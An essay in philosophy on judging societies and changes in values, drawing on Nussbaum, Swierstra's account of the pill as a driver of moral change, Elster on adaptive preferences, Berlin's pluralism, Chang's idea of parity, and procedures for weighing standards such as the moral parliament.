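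Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* that the content of norms is largely arbitrary, and that different societies often develop opposing standards that work equally well. They likewise treat rationality as keeping to whatever standards of justification a community enforces. Some communities want a logical proof and others want a good story. This is a problem for MacAskill's hope that better arguments will win over time, because people may not agree about which arguments are better.

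Moral standards can be arbitrary in their details even though 961 of 962 moral judgements favoured cooperation. Respect for property answers a need that people share, so nearly every society may have that rule while differing over whether a person can own land, a song or a wife.

Some of that variation is harmless and some isn't. It matters little whether a country drives on the left or the right, as long as everyone does the same. A rule that a man may beat his wife can be just as stable and automatic, but it harms her. Leibo and colleagues accept in the 2024 paper that a shared sense of what is appropriate can stabilise bad behaviour, but to call the behaviour bad they need a standard other than the community's own. They also judge norms by whether they help people live together, which is itself a modest standard for every society.

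### Nussbaum's answer

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum defends a more demanding universal standard in *Women and Human Development* (2000), which draws on her visits to women's groups in India. She thinks a decent society must give each person a minimum level of ten capabilities, the things people are really able to do and be. They include living a life of normal length, being healthy, being safe from assault, using one's mind, forming attachments, planning one's own life, playing, and having some control over one's political and material surroundings.

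Capabilities differ from primary goods because people need different amounts of money and help to do the same things. Someone who uses a wheelchair may have the same income as their neighbour and still be unable to get into the town hall. Nussbaum asks only that people have each capability, not that they use it. A person who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but could choose to eat. By the same reasoning, an Amish farmer who thinks voting is wrong can still support everyone's right to vote.

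She has several replies to the charge that she is imposing Western values. People within a culture disagree, and the women she met in India often argued with their own traditions. Most traditions don't accept relativism, since their followers believe that what they teach is true, so anyone who defends relativism out of respect for local beliefs contradicts most of those traditions. And although a dying language might deserve protection merely for being different, a practice that harms people does not.

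Nussbaum does not rely on what people say they want. In a dry part of Andhra Pradesh she met badly malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. They had apparently not been angry about this until a government programme taught them that they were entitled to better. A survey taken before then would have made them look content. The argument is persuasive about water, but it gives whoever writes the list considerable power. Alison Jaggar objected in 2006 that Nussbaum in effect decides which people's opinions are well enough informed to count. Nussbaum presents the list as open to revision, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

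Her approach still gives a judge the most defensible way to apply common standards to very different societies. Every society must protect people from catastrophe, because people have to be alive to have any capabilities. Every society must also meet a weak form of the steering standard, which requires that people have some say over their surroundings and can leave. Societies don't have to pursue more wealth than the minimum requires or keep every future open. The Amish meet most of these requirements, though the doubt about schooling remains.

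The minimum applies to each person rather than to the community, and that affects who may refuse a technology. The gardener in the *Zhuangzi* may keep carrying his pitcher. A council of men can't use his example to defend refusing a pump for a village where only the women carry water, because he carried the water himself.

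## Whose values count when technology changes values

Suppose the village gets its pump, and twenty years later nearly everyone there approves of it. The gardener in the *Zhuangzi* would not take their approval as evidence that the pump had been good for them. He thought that using machines changes people's hearts, so he would expect them to like the pump by then either way.

His objection applies to any technology that changes the values by which people later judge it. Their approval may mean that the change was good, or only that their values changed thoroughly. Disapproval beforehand isn't much better evidence, because the people who disapprove have never lived with the technology.

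### How a device can change a moral rule

Philosophers call this process technomoral change. The Dutch philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra (2013), in *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change*, argues that morality consists mostly of routines that people follow without thinking. When a new technology disturbs a routine, people argue about it and either keep the old rule or settle into a new one. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) notes that new values can also become routine with little public debate.

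A technology can reveal what people are doing to each other. When Swierstra was young, a polite host offered guests cigarettes. Then X-rays and computers helped show that smoking causes cancer, and the same gesture became shocking. A technology can also turn fate into choice. Parents who can have an embryo tested for a serious disease must decide whether to do so, and other people may hold them responsible for the outcome even if they decline.

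Swierstra calls the contraceptive pill "a motor of moral change". It worked mainly by removing a penalty for sex, the risk of pregnancy. Swierstra writes that in the Netherlands before the pill, the dominant morality allowed sex only within marriage and only to have children. Abortion was a crime, and the law did not recognise that a husband could rape his wife. Over the following decades, sex before marriage became acceptable, couples began to plan their children, and marital rape became a crime.

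He does not think the pill was the only cause. Some Dutch people still live by the old rules, and others had abandoned them long before the pill arrived. He compares morality to a force field in which rival values pull against each other, and the pill strengthened some that had been weak. It also reversed an argument among family doctors. Most had discouraged contraceptives because these often failed, and the doctors felt partly responsible for the abortions that followed. Once a reliable contraceptive existed, the same worry about abortion became a reason to prescribe it.

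Ibo van de Poel (2022), in *Understanding value change*, adds that the pill was less taboo than the condom because women don't take it at the time of sex and some take it for other medical reasons. By 1976, 40% of Dutch women were using it. He also cites evidence that many people's private values had begun to shift before the pill arrived, while the public rules stayed the same. This can happen because people often obey a rule they privately dislike if they believe everyone else supports it.

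### Did the pill cause the sexual revolution?

Historians of the United States are more sceptical. PBS reports that most of them now think the pill and the sexual revolution merely "collided". Linda Gordon and Elaine Tyler May told The Scientist that the usual story is wrong or exaggerated. According to the historian Alan Petigny, premarital sex and single motherhood increased much more between the 1940s and 1960, when regulators approved the pill, than during the 1960s (University of Florida, *Coital conservatism ended before birth control pill arrived, says researcher*, 2010). For much of that decade, doctors generally prescribed the first pill only to married women, according to History News Network.

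Ethicists still give the pill more credit. 4TU.Ethics' *Is Pornography a Socially Disruptive Technology?* (2026) says it "greatly contributed" to the sexual revolution. Both sides could be right if the pill sped up a change already under way. The Dutch case may also differ from the American one. Existing values also influenced who gained from the pill. Marie and Zwiers found in *Religious Barriers to Birth Control Access* that when Dutch minors gained legal access to the pill in 1970, those from religiously conservative areas were less likely to benefit.

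American attitudes to premarital sex changed later than behaviour. In 1968, according to figures in VoxEU, about 40% of 19-year-old women had had premarital sex, but only 15% of women had a permissive attitude to it. By 1983 the figures were 73% and 45%. We would expect this if people come to accept what they and their friends already do. The change in behaviour is weaker evidence about values. The economist Gary Becker, quoted in another VoxEU article, argued that more premarital sex was partly a rational response to better contraception and did not prove that young people valued sex more. A woman who had always wanted to sleep with her fiancé, but feared pregnancy, could act differently without changing her values.

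Van de Poel argues that explaining a change in values is largely separate from judging it. Someone can accept the whole history of the pill and still call the new morality progress, regress, neutral or too uncertain to judge. That is correct, but the history affects how much to trust people's later approval. If values were already shifting for other reasons, that approval is not simply a product of the pill, and the gardener's objection is somewhat weaker.

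### Four standpoints

The table judges one change, the general acceptance of sex before marriage in the Netherlands, from four standpoints.

| Whose values? | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The people before | Fails | The dominant morality condemned it |
| The people after | Passes | Most people now accept it |
| Both, where they agree | Fails | The earlier generation would have objected |
| Idealised values | Unclear | It depends on whether informed, reflective people would still object |

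People who lived before a technology have an advantage as judges because it had not influenced them. But they would have condemned many changes that now look like clear improvements, and what they said in public may not have been what they thought.

People can at least say what they hoped a technology would do. Dutch doctors hoped that reliable contraception would reduce abortions. Van de Poel reports that it made little difference to the abortion rate, probably because two effects cancelled out. Women had fewer accidental pregnancies, but couples came to see children as something to plan and so were more likely to end an accidental pregnancy. The pill achieved little by the doctors' own standard, probably because it had changed other people's values.

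People who live after a technological change know what living with the technology is like. Van de Poel suggests treating values as beliefs about what is good, which people can be justified in changing when they have new information or experience. But later generations can be unfair to earlier ones. In *Personal reflections on new book, Sex before the Sexual Revolution*, Szreter and Fisher complain of a "condescending Whig tendency" among historians to present the history of sex in marriage as a rescue from Victorian ignorance.

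A more basic problem is that the people who live after a change exist only on the path their society took. If one of two similar countries adopts the pill and the other bans it, the people of each might prefer their own way of life fifty years later. Each path would then be good by the values of the people who live there, so we couldn't use this standpoint to decide which country chose better.

Requiring the generations before and after a change to both approve of it avoids favouring either, but it gives each a veto. The abolition of slavery would fail this test if slaveholders counted as part of the earlier generation. The test works better when applied to one effect at a time. In a 1938 American poll cited by History News Network, about four in five women approved of using birth control. Married couples' use of the pill therefore comes close to passing in the United States, although the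 acceptance of premarital sex does not.

Idealised values are those that people would hold if they were well informed and had reflected carefully. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is an ambitious version of this idea. Idealisation could correct the ignorance of people before a technological change and the complacency of people after it, but nobody can observe the result, and the judge has to decide what counts as ideal. For example, the judge must decide whether a reflective Catholic in 1960 should treat the Church's teaching as knowledge or set it aside as a bias. Van de Poel points out that any choice of ideal conditions is itself a value judgement. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* also argues against expecting moral views to converge even under reasonably good conditions. If they don't converge, this standpoint would give several verdicts.

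### Getting used to too little

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster studied people who stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. He called these changed wants adaptive preferences. One of his examples was the Industrial Revolution in Britain. If people's wants rose faster than their incomes, they may have become richer and more frustrated. A judge who counts only satisfied wants would have to call that a failure and praise a society that kept its people content by teaching them to want very little.

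Elster suggested a way to distinguish adaptation from learning. Suppose someone moves from the city to the country and comes to prefer the country. If they move back and soon prefer the city again, they are probably just adjusting to wherever they live. If they still prefer the country after moving back, they have more likely learned something.

The economist Amartya Sen showed how badly adaptation can mislead a survey. In 1944, the year after the great famine in Bengal, researchers near Calcutta asked widows and widowers about their health. Of the widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of the widows. Widows were among the most deprived people in India, and Sen thought they had learned to expect so little that they didn't see their condition as poor health. The women Nussbaum met in Andhra Pradesh had adapted in much the same way.

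Nussbaum thinks adaptation is sometimes good. Many children dream of being the best opera singer in the world, and most are better off giving it up. She distinguishes this from a woman's resignation to hunger by using her list of capabilities, which includes being healthy but not being a star.

Other philosophers have looked for a test that needs no such list. In 1991, John Christman proposed that a desire is a person's own if they would not object to how they came to have it, once they understood the process. A woman who learns that she expects little food because her family always fed her brothers first may well object, while someone whose grandmother taught them to love music probably won't.

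But people judge the process that changed their values by the values it gave them. Suppose a company puts a drug in the water supply that makes people admire the company and approve of the drug. Everyone who learns the truth is delighted, so the drug passes if their approval is the test. One reply, which Christman built into his test, is that people under the influence of such a drug can't reflect properly. But then the judge needs a standard for proper reflection, and the approval of the people being tested can't supply it.

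Appealing to people's desires about their own desires doesn't solve this. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to be free of the craving, and the second desire seems a better guide to what the smoker values. Van de Poel accepts this but adds that such second-order desires can be unethical too. A soldier might, for example, wish he felt less pity for civilians.

The test is still worth using if its standard is stated openly. In a modest version, a change passes if people could learn the relevant facts, hear objections, and refuse without ruining their lives. The drugged town fails because nobody could refuse the water. These conditions are values too, but people who disagree about sex or religion can often accept them.

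### Preparing for values that nobody holds yet

Some philosophers want to study changes in values before they happen. In *Axiological Futurism*, John Danaher proposes systematically studying how people's ideas of good and bad might change. He complains that writers about the long-term future often imagine enormous changes in technology while assuming people's values will hardly change.

Danaher describes three ways in which a society's values can change. People may widen the circle of those whose interests count, as they did when they abolished slavery, or narrow it, as they did when fascism spread. They may add something to their list of goods and evils or remove something from it, as many did when they stopped thinking of contraception as wrong. Or they may keep the same list and rank its items differently. To explore where these changes could lead, he sketches a triangle whose corners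 are societies that prize individual, collective or artificial intelligence. Each corner has its own values, and real societies lie between them.

He presents this as informed speculation for planning, not as a prediction, but describing future values can help to bring them about. People who dislike privacy rules can argue for abolishing them on the grounds that privacy is disappearing anyway. Swierstra describes a similar argument from promoters of new technology, who say that vaccination, trains and test-tube babies once appalled people, and that the public will get used to the latest invention too. They may be right, but people can also get used to bad things.

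Danaher distinguishes how values will change from how they should change. In *The normative significance of future moral revolutions*, Danaher and Hopster (2022) identify eight ways the prospect of future change might matter to people's values today, without endorsing any. The right response depends partly on how confident people are about what is coming. Someone confident that later generations will condemn factory farming, and for good reasons, has grounds to oppose it now. Someone who knows only that some present conviction will look terrible can't tell which one to drop, but has a reason to keep laws easy to change.

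The words "for good reasons" matter. A dictator who controls every school can confidently predict that the next generation will admire him, but that prediction gives nobody alive today a reason to admire him.

### "Great on its own terms"

Nate Soares, who works on the dangers of advanced AI, offers a different answer in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022). He thinks a small group of people may have to take drastic action to stop AI from destroying the world. If so, he argues, they must not use their power to decide what happens afterwards. They should aim for a future that is "great on its own terms" and leave the larger decisions to a process that allows for moral growth. To show why permanently fixing today's values would be a tragedy, he asks readers to imagine that the Romans had fixed theirs two thousand years ago.

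The philosopher Regina Rini (2015) shares C. S. Lewis's worry about one age shaping the next, and adds that the technology to do so would probably belong to those who benefit from existing power. Future people might justly resent the "thumbprint on their moral scale", even though they couldn't escape its influence.

Critics object that a future has no terms of its own, because only people can value things. If judging a future on its own terms means asking whether the people living in it will like it, then a world of contented slaves qualifies, and so does one that locks in Roman values and educates its subjects well enough to accept them. If it means that their values must have developed in a healthy way, then somebody has to decide what is healthy, and they can only use the values they have now. Most of the many ways to let values evolve are bad, and choosing a good one also depends on the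 values of whoever chooses.

Soares's defenders reply that he never asked for a process without any basis in human values. He wanted to stop whoever controls the AI from putting their own opinions ahead of everyone else's and ahead of what people might later learn. This is a good answer to the charge that the phrase is meaningless, but it means that the phrase depends on present values, such as fairness and a willingness to be corrected. Soares's Roman example also depends on them. The Romans would have been pleased with their success, which looks like a tragedy only to someone who already believes that morality has improved since.

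"Don't fix your own opinions permanently" is a clear and useful rule for people with great power. But "great on its own terms" is too vague a standard for judging whether a future went well, unless the judge says which present values it includes.

### Progress, drift and manipulation

A change in values is moral progress if the new values are better than the old. Drift is change through habit, imitation or generational replacement, with little regard for whether the new values are better. Hanson's cultural drift is one version. Manipulation is change that someone causes by bypassing other people's judgement.

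A change in values can be progress even if drift or manipulation caused it, because progress describes the direction of the change, not its cause. A generation might drift into treating animals more kindly, and a government might manipulate people into giving up a cruel custom. Evidence about causes therefore can't prove that values improved, but it can show how much weight people's approval of the change deserves.

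| What to look for | People had good reasons | Drift | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What came before the change | New facts or experience, and open argument | New habits, with little discussion | A campaign by people who stood to gain |
| What people say when asked why | They can answer the main objections | "Everyone does it" | They repeat claims that someone chose for them |
| What happens when they learn how it came about | Most still approve | Some lose interest in defending it | Many feel cheated |

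The growing acceptance of road deaths shows how difficult it can be to separate drift in values from deliberate efforts to change them. Drift probably played a part, since people who grow up with cars take them for granted. But the historian Peter Norton showed in *Fighting Traffic* (2008) that motor clubs and car dealers also campaigned to shift the blame from drivers to pedestrians, partly by popularising "jaywalker" as an insult. An industry group also supplied newspapers with accident reports that tended to blame pedestrians. Anyone judging whether the car was a change for the better should therefore give the later acceptance of road deaths little weight, even if the car was worth having for other reasons.

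The pill looks better on this evidence. Churches, doctors and feminists argued about it in public, and many women had wanted reliable birth control long before it was available to them. Few people who now accept sex before marriage would feel cheated on learning that the pill had made it safer. But some pressure was less visible. Swierstra points out that the pill could leave a woman with a domineering husband worse off, because she could no longer refuse sex by warning that she might get pregnant.

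The recognition of marital rape is the strongest case for moral progress. Lawmakers finally took account of what wives had suffered, and few people who understand the old law want it back. Calling this progress still requires a standard, that a wife's consent matters as much as her husband's, and anyone making that judgment should be willing to defend the standard against the views of earlier generations. The acceptance of premarital sex is harder to judge, because informed people still disagree about whether chastity is a virtue or only made sense when sex was riskier. For someone who can't settle that question, the right verdict is the last of van de Poel's four, that the change is too uncertain to judge.

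## What to do when the standards conflict

A judge who has settled on a standpoint may still find that a society does well by one standard and badly by another. Sometimes this happens because a society can improve on one standard only by doing worse on the other.

### Four conflicts

Stability conflicts with openness to correction, because whatever makes good rules hard to overturn also makes bad ones hard to overturn. West Germany's constitution of 1949 forbids amendments that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. Its drafters remembered that parliament had voted in 1933 to give Hitler's government dictatorial powers. The American constitution used the same device to protect the slave trade, forbidding any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves. A partial remedy is to protect the means of correction, such as free elections, more strongly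 than any particular policy.

Coherence conflicts with diversity, because a common rule often works only if nearly everyone follows it. Minnesota required slow vehicles to carry an orange-red triangle so that drivers approaching fast from behind would immediately recognise them as slow. Some strict Amish refused to put the triangle on their buggies, because they thought the colour too loud and did not want to trust in a worldly symbol. In 1990 the state's supreme court let them use reflective tape and a red lantern instead. The exception caused other people little trouble because so few needed it, but if every community designed its own warning sign, drivers wouldn't recognise any of them.

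The third conflict is between rule by the wise and self-government. In 1861 John Stuart Mill proposed giving educated people extra votes, so that nearly everyone would have a say but not an equal one. But someone has to decide who is wise. For decades the best-known expert on lead in petrol worked for the industry, and a public that deferred to him would have kept leaded petrol. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, face a modern version of the problem, because they want AI systems that help people live well. They accept "consented guidance", in which people authorise a system to hold them to their own longer-term goals, and reject "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets the goals. The distinction works for human experts too, but only when the people who consent are the ones who bear the results, so a town can't consent to a dam on behalf of people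 in the valley below it.

Finally, effective steering conflicts with dispersed power, because steering a society requires the power to stop people who would take it in another direction. Sharing that power widely helps less than it seems to. Carlsmith, discussing C. S. Lewis's fear that one age might fix the values of all later ones, points out that even if everyone alive decided democratically, they would be very few compared with the people affected. But he also takes seriously the worry that a future nobody steers will end in disaster.

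### Berlin on unavoidable loss

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin (1909–97) argued that people will never be rid of such conflicts. People value liberty, equality, justice and mercy, among other things, for their own sake, but some of these exclude each other when taken to the full. Berlin wrote in *The Pursuit of the Ideal* that "total liberty for wolves is death to the lambs". A court that gives every criminal exactly what they deserve has no room for mercy. More wealth or cleverness would not help, because the conflict comes from the values themselves. Berlin therefore thought that a perfect world, in which all good things coexist, was incoherent as well as out of reach. People have to choose between values, and may lose something irreplaceable when they do.

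Berlin thought it was dangerous to believe that all values must in the end be compatible. In a passage quoted in Big Sky Ideas' *Isaiah Berlin and altars of history* (2012), he connects this old faith with the sacrifice of individuals to great causes. If a perfect society is possible, almost any sacrifice may seem justified to achieve it. In a late address printed by The Great Ideas (2022), Berlin admitted that he had no dramatic alternative and recommended compromise, "so much liberty for so much equality", to prevent the worst.

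Several of the conflicts above fit his argument. In the passage quoted in The Dish's *Quote For The Day* (2014), he said that spontaneity can't be fully reconciled with planning and organisation. But his argument concerns values that people pursue to the full, and a society may be able to have a good deal of both planning and spontaneity, which may be all it needs. Some conflicts also turn out to be practical rather than inherent. For instance, encrypted screening of DNA orders eased a conflict between safety and privacy. A judge should ask whether anyone has seriously tried to avoid a loss before accepting it as unavoidable.

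### The monist's reply

Pluralists often appeal to regret. Someone who rightly chooses the better of two options can still regret giving up the other. That regret would seem odd if the options offered only different amounts of the same thing, as when someone chooses a ten-pound note over a five-pound note.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006), the philosopher Thomas Hurka answers that monists can explain why people regret what they gave up even when they chose rightly. Suppose someone can give either five units of pleasure to one person or ten to another. Giving the ten is right, but it is reasonable to be sorry that the first person gets nothing, even if pleasure is the only basic value. Pluralists object that this is not a *moral* loss on the monist's own view, since only the total counts morally. They may be right, but then regret is weak evidence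 for either side, because people aren't good at telling which of their regrets are moral.

Monists can also explain why some goods seem impossible to trade for others. A worker gains a great deal from the first thousand jobs within reach and almost nothing from the millionth. If gains shrink in this way, access to more jobs will never make up for a child's death, even if both matter only through their effect on happiness. Monists also claim that their view is simpler, because they can explain what makes knowledge, friendship and health valuable, while pluralists can only list them. Patricia Marino replies that a simpler explanation is better only if it is true, and that if there are several basic values, a theory with only one leaves something out.

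The dispute between monists and pluralists matters less for practical verdicts than it appears, because monists also have to make trade-offs. It matters most after the decision. Even if the car was worth having, a pluralist may think that society still owes something, such as safer roads, to the people killed in crashes and their families.

### Neither better, worse nor equal

Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, draws a distinction that people often miss. Two values are incommensurable if no common unit measures both, while two options are incomparable if no ranking of any kind holds between them. The lack of a common unit doesn't prove that there is no ranking. Chang introduces the distinction with the Pythagoreans of ancient Greece, who found that no unit, however small, fits a whole number of times into both the side of a square and its diagonal. The two lengths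 are incommensurable in the original sense, but anyone can see that the diagonal is longer.

Sometimes, though, neither option seems better and they don't seem equal either. The best-known argument that this really happens is the small-improvement argument, which Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, illustrates with careers in law and philosophy. It can also compare Dallas, as a place to live, with an Amish district in Lancaster County:

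1. Dallas is neither better nor worse than the Amish district.
2. Dallas with commutes one minute shorter would be better than Dallas as it is.
3. Dallas with the shorter commutes would still not be better than the Amish district.
4. If Dallas and the Amish district were equally good, anything better than Dallas would also be better than the Amish district.
5. So Dallas is not better than the Amish district, not worse, and not equally good.

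The obvious objection is that one option might be slightly better, but the comparison is too difficult for us to tell. Chang replies with a case where ignorance is less plausible. Someone tastes a sharp, full-bodied coffee and a fragrant jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to them. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but still not better than the coffee. It is hard to see what fact about their own taste they are missing. This reply is convincing for drinks but less so for cities, because there is always more to find out about a city.

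Others, including John Broome, think the trouble is vagueness. "Bald" has borderline cases that counting the hairs more carefully doesn't settle, and "better than" may have them too. On this view it is neither true nor false that Dallas is better, whereas Chang thinks it is false.

If the argument works, the two options might be incomparable, but Chang thinks that many such options can still be compared. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other. Chang imagines a long line of sculptors, from Michelangelo down to a very bad one called Talentlessi, each slightly less creative than the one before in a single respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. If one small step up the line can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Mozart is comparable to every sculptor in it, including Michelangelo. Chang says that Mozart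 and Michelangelo are "on a par", a fourth relation in addition to better, worse and equal. The weak point is the claim about small steps, since a similar claim about single hairs would lead to the false conclusion that nobody is bald. Chang argues that the two cases differ, but critics aren't persuaded.

Parity would be awkward for anyone who wants to score societies, because two numbers are always either equal or unequal. Chang, in *Parity, interval value, and choice*, argues that it doesn't work to give each society a range instead and call two societies on a par when their ranges overlap. One way to see why is to suppose that Dallas and the Amish district are on a par, and that a small improvement to either leaves them so. Improved Dallas is better than Dallas, so its range must lie wholly above Dallas's. The Amish district's range must overlap both, so it must stretch across the gap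 between them. By the same reasoning, Dallas's range must stretch across the gap between the ranges of the Amish district and an improved Amish district. The ranges for Dallas and the Amish district would then each have to reach higher than the other, which is impossible.

In *Incommensurability and Intransitivity in Longtermism*, Yeoh (2025) uses parity to question whether anyone can rank all possible futures on one scale, as MacAskill does with his percentages.

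When options are on a par, a series of choices can each look acceptable and still leave people worse off. A city might reasonably replace its trams with cars, and later reasonably replace the cars with trams slightly worse than the ones it scrapped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes two answers to this problem. Broome thinks people may change their minds only if they disown the earlier decision. Chang thinks that committing to one option gives people a new reason to stay with it. On either view, the city should recall why it chose cars before replacing them.

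### Three societies, four scores

Most people who compare societies use some procedure for combining standards, even if they don't describe it. Suppose a judge ignores the doubts about using numbers and gives each of three societies a score out of ten.

| Society | Stability | Coherence | Wisdom | Steering | Average with equal weights | Average with weights of 0.15, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
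| A | 9 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 6.5 | 5.7 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.2 |

A weighted sum multiplies each score by the importance of its standard and adds up the results. With equal weights, A wins easily. If stability and coherence are weighted equally with each other, and so are wisdom and steering, B wins only if wisdom and steering together have more than two-thirds of the total weight.

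This procedure assumes that a step from 4 to 5 on steering is worth as much as a step from 8 to 9, and that a fixed number of points on stability makes up for each point lost on steering. If the scores only rank the societies, adding them makes no sense. If A scored 6 and 5 on stability and coherence instead of 9 and 8, it would still rank first on both, but its average would fall to 5.0 and B would win.

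A judge can also cheat by splitting one standard into several, which gives it more weight without changing the scores or openly changing the weights. Steering, for example, requires foresight, concern for distant results and coordination. If the judge lists these as three separate standards and gives A and B their steering scores on each, A and B tie across the six equally weighted standards. If the judge then adds accountability as a fourth part of steering, with the same scores, B comes out ahead.

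A judge can also cheat by rescaling the scores. Suppose the judge gives the best society on each standard 1 and the worst 0. With equal weights, A and B now tie at 0.5. The judge then adds a society that nobody would choose, which scores 1 on stability and 4, 5 and 4 on the other standards. Its stability score becomes the new 0, so B's rises from 0 to 0.5 and B wins.

A judge can instead set a minimum level for each standard and reject any society that falls below one. A minimum of 5 on steering excludes A, however stable it is. The judge needs a meaningful cut-off for each standard but doesn't have to decide how much of one is worth how much of another. This rule suits values whose loss people think gains on other standards can't make up for. Many would say, for example, that no amount of stability makes up for a government its people can't remove.

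The cut-off also makes this rule easy to abuse. Someone who prefers A can require a 5 on coherence instead, which excludes B and C. Requiring a 5 on everything excludes all three. A score just below the minimum counts the same as one far below it, which gives officials a reason to work hard on whichever score is just below the line and neglect the rest. A judge should therefore defend each minimum before seeing the scores, ideally by describing what happens to people below it.

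Dominance needs the fewest assumptions, since it requires only a ranking of the societies on each standard. One society dominates another if it is at least as good on every standard and better on at least one. B dominates C because they tie on stability and coherence and B is ahead on the other two, so no set of positive weights can make C the best of the three. But dominance doesn't rank A against B or C.

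It also assumes that the list of standards is complete. Chang has argued that adding pleasure to a life can make it worse by upsetting the balance between its different goods. Likewise, B's extra power to steer might do harm in a society whose institutions fit together so badly. Brian Hedden and Daniel Muñoz reply that balance also matters, so it belongs on the list. They are probably right, but if the list can grow, anyone who favors C can add a standard on which C is slightly ahead, such as quiet streets, and B no longer dominates. The judge can fairly ask whether anyone cared about quiet streets before they were needed to defend C.

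### A parliament in the head

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes a procedure for someone who isn't sure which moral theory is right. Bostrom first suggested it in 2006. The person imagines a parliament and gives each theory delegates in proportion to how likely they think it is to be true. The delegates bargain and then vote.

In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, pasta with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She has 40% confidence in a theory that counts only human welfare, which favours the pie. She gives 30% to a theory that counts pigs but not clams, 10% to one that counts all animals, and 20% to a simple ban on eating pork. If she follows her favourite theory, she orders the pie, though she is 60% sure this is wrong. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible,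 she orders the clams, which have a 50% chance of being permissible. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably settle on the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

Their voting rule encourages such compromises. Delegates bargain in the belief that a lottery will decide, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes, so even a large majority has a reason to offer something to a small minority. In fact, the option with the most votes wins, which avoids the risk of a lottery picking something almost everyone hates. The delegates must not know this, which is easy to arrange when they are imaginary, but a real committee would soon find out.

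A judge can give the parliament's seats to standards instead of theories. If each standard has 25 delegates, those for stability and coherence vote for A, those for wisdom and steering vote for B, and the vote is tied. B wins if wisdom and steering have more than half the seats, whereas the weighted sum required two-thirds of the weight. The threshold is lower because a simple vote ignores that A leads by four points on its two standards, while B leads by only two on the others.

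Bargaining can help if someone proposes a fourth society, D, which scores 7, 6, 6 and 5. D is halfway between A and B on every standard, so its weighted sum is always halfway between theirs and can never beat both. Delegates who fear a very bad result more than they want a very good one would still prefer D to a gamble between A and B. D is also the only one of the four societies that scores at least 5 on every standard. Because delegates can propose compromises for future policy but not for past events, the parliament is more useful for choosing a policy than for judging history.

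The delegates don't need a common scale, but they can bargain only if they know how strongly they feel about each option by their own standards. The parliament is also less vulnerable to what philosophers call fanaticism. In a weighted sum without a fixed range, a theory on which killing an insect is as bad as killing a person could dominate Kira's decisions even if she thought it almost certainly false, whereas in the parliament it would get only a few seats.

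The parliament's main weakness is the agenda. Suppose three equal groups of delegates are choosing between transport plans:

- One group ranks cars first, trams second and bicycles last.
- Another ranks trams first, bicycles second and cars last.
- The remaining group ranks bicycles first, cars second and trams last.

Two-thirds of the delegates prefer cars to trams, two-thirds prefer trams to bicycles, and two-thirds prefer bicycles to cars. If they vote on two plans at a time, the plan that enters last wins, so whoever sets the order can choose the result. Newberry and Ord accept this as a serious defect. The delegates could avoid it by settling every decision they will ever face in one bargain, but nobody could work out what they would agree to. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, have since developed the idea with the mathematics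 of bargaining.

### What a score leaves out

A score of 4 on steering doesn't show what people wanted a say in, or why. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that losing such information does great harm. A record of someone's choices may show that they put work before friends, but not whether they did so out of ambition or under pressure. A social media user may want real connection, but the company tracks this as daily users, and its investors see it as quarterly revenue.

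One proposal is to use "thick models of value", which are structured descriptions of what people care about and how one value supports another. These models should separate values from cravings and passing fashions, represent goods that people can only have together, such as trust in a community, and guide decisions in new situations. Suppose one group ranks free speech above limits on harmful posts and another does the reverse, so that they seem to have opposite tastes. Their reasons, such as finding the truth and protecting people's dignity, give them something to discuss and may help them find a rule that serves both.

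The proposal would make compromises like D easier to find, but it can't remove the conflict if the reasons are incompatible too. Whoever builds the model also has to make a value judgement about what counts as a value and what is only a craving. Edelman and colleagues list a few early examples but describe the approach as still mostly theoretical.

### Living together without agreeing

Even if one person had a perfect procedure for weighing the standards, millions of others in the same society would still weigh them differently. Political philosophers have suggested several ways for them all to live under the same laws.

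Rawls's answer, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), was an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same basic political principles for different reasons. Take the rule that doctors may not experiment on patients without their consent. A Catholic may support it because each person has a soul, a follower of Kant because nobody should use another person merely as a tool, and a utilitarian because patients who fear doctors avoid them. When people with such different views disagree about a law, Rawls wanted them to offer reasons that the others could accept. According to Barrett and Schmidt's *Moral uncertainty and public justification*, liberals of this kind hold that the state may act only if it can justify its action to all *reasonable* people.

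Much depends on who counts as reasonable and on what happens when the state can't justify any policy to everyone. If banning a technology counts as state action but leaving it alone does not, the technology goes ahead whenever disagreement is unresolved. That default is hardly neutral, because the state will usually be enforcing the inventor's patents and contracts, and people who wanted to live without the technology may be unable to.

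The British philosopher John Gray thought Rawls expected too much agreement. In *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), he argued that liberal principles can't settle conflicts between values because the principles contain the same conflicts. For example, freedom of information can clash with privacy, and people with different ideas of a good life will balance the two differently. Gray wanted a *modus vivendi*, terms of peace between people who will never agree on how to live. He still thought a legitimate regime had to keep the peace under law, meet basic needs, protect minorities and let people remove the government without violence.

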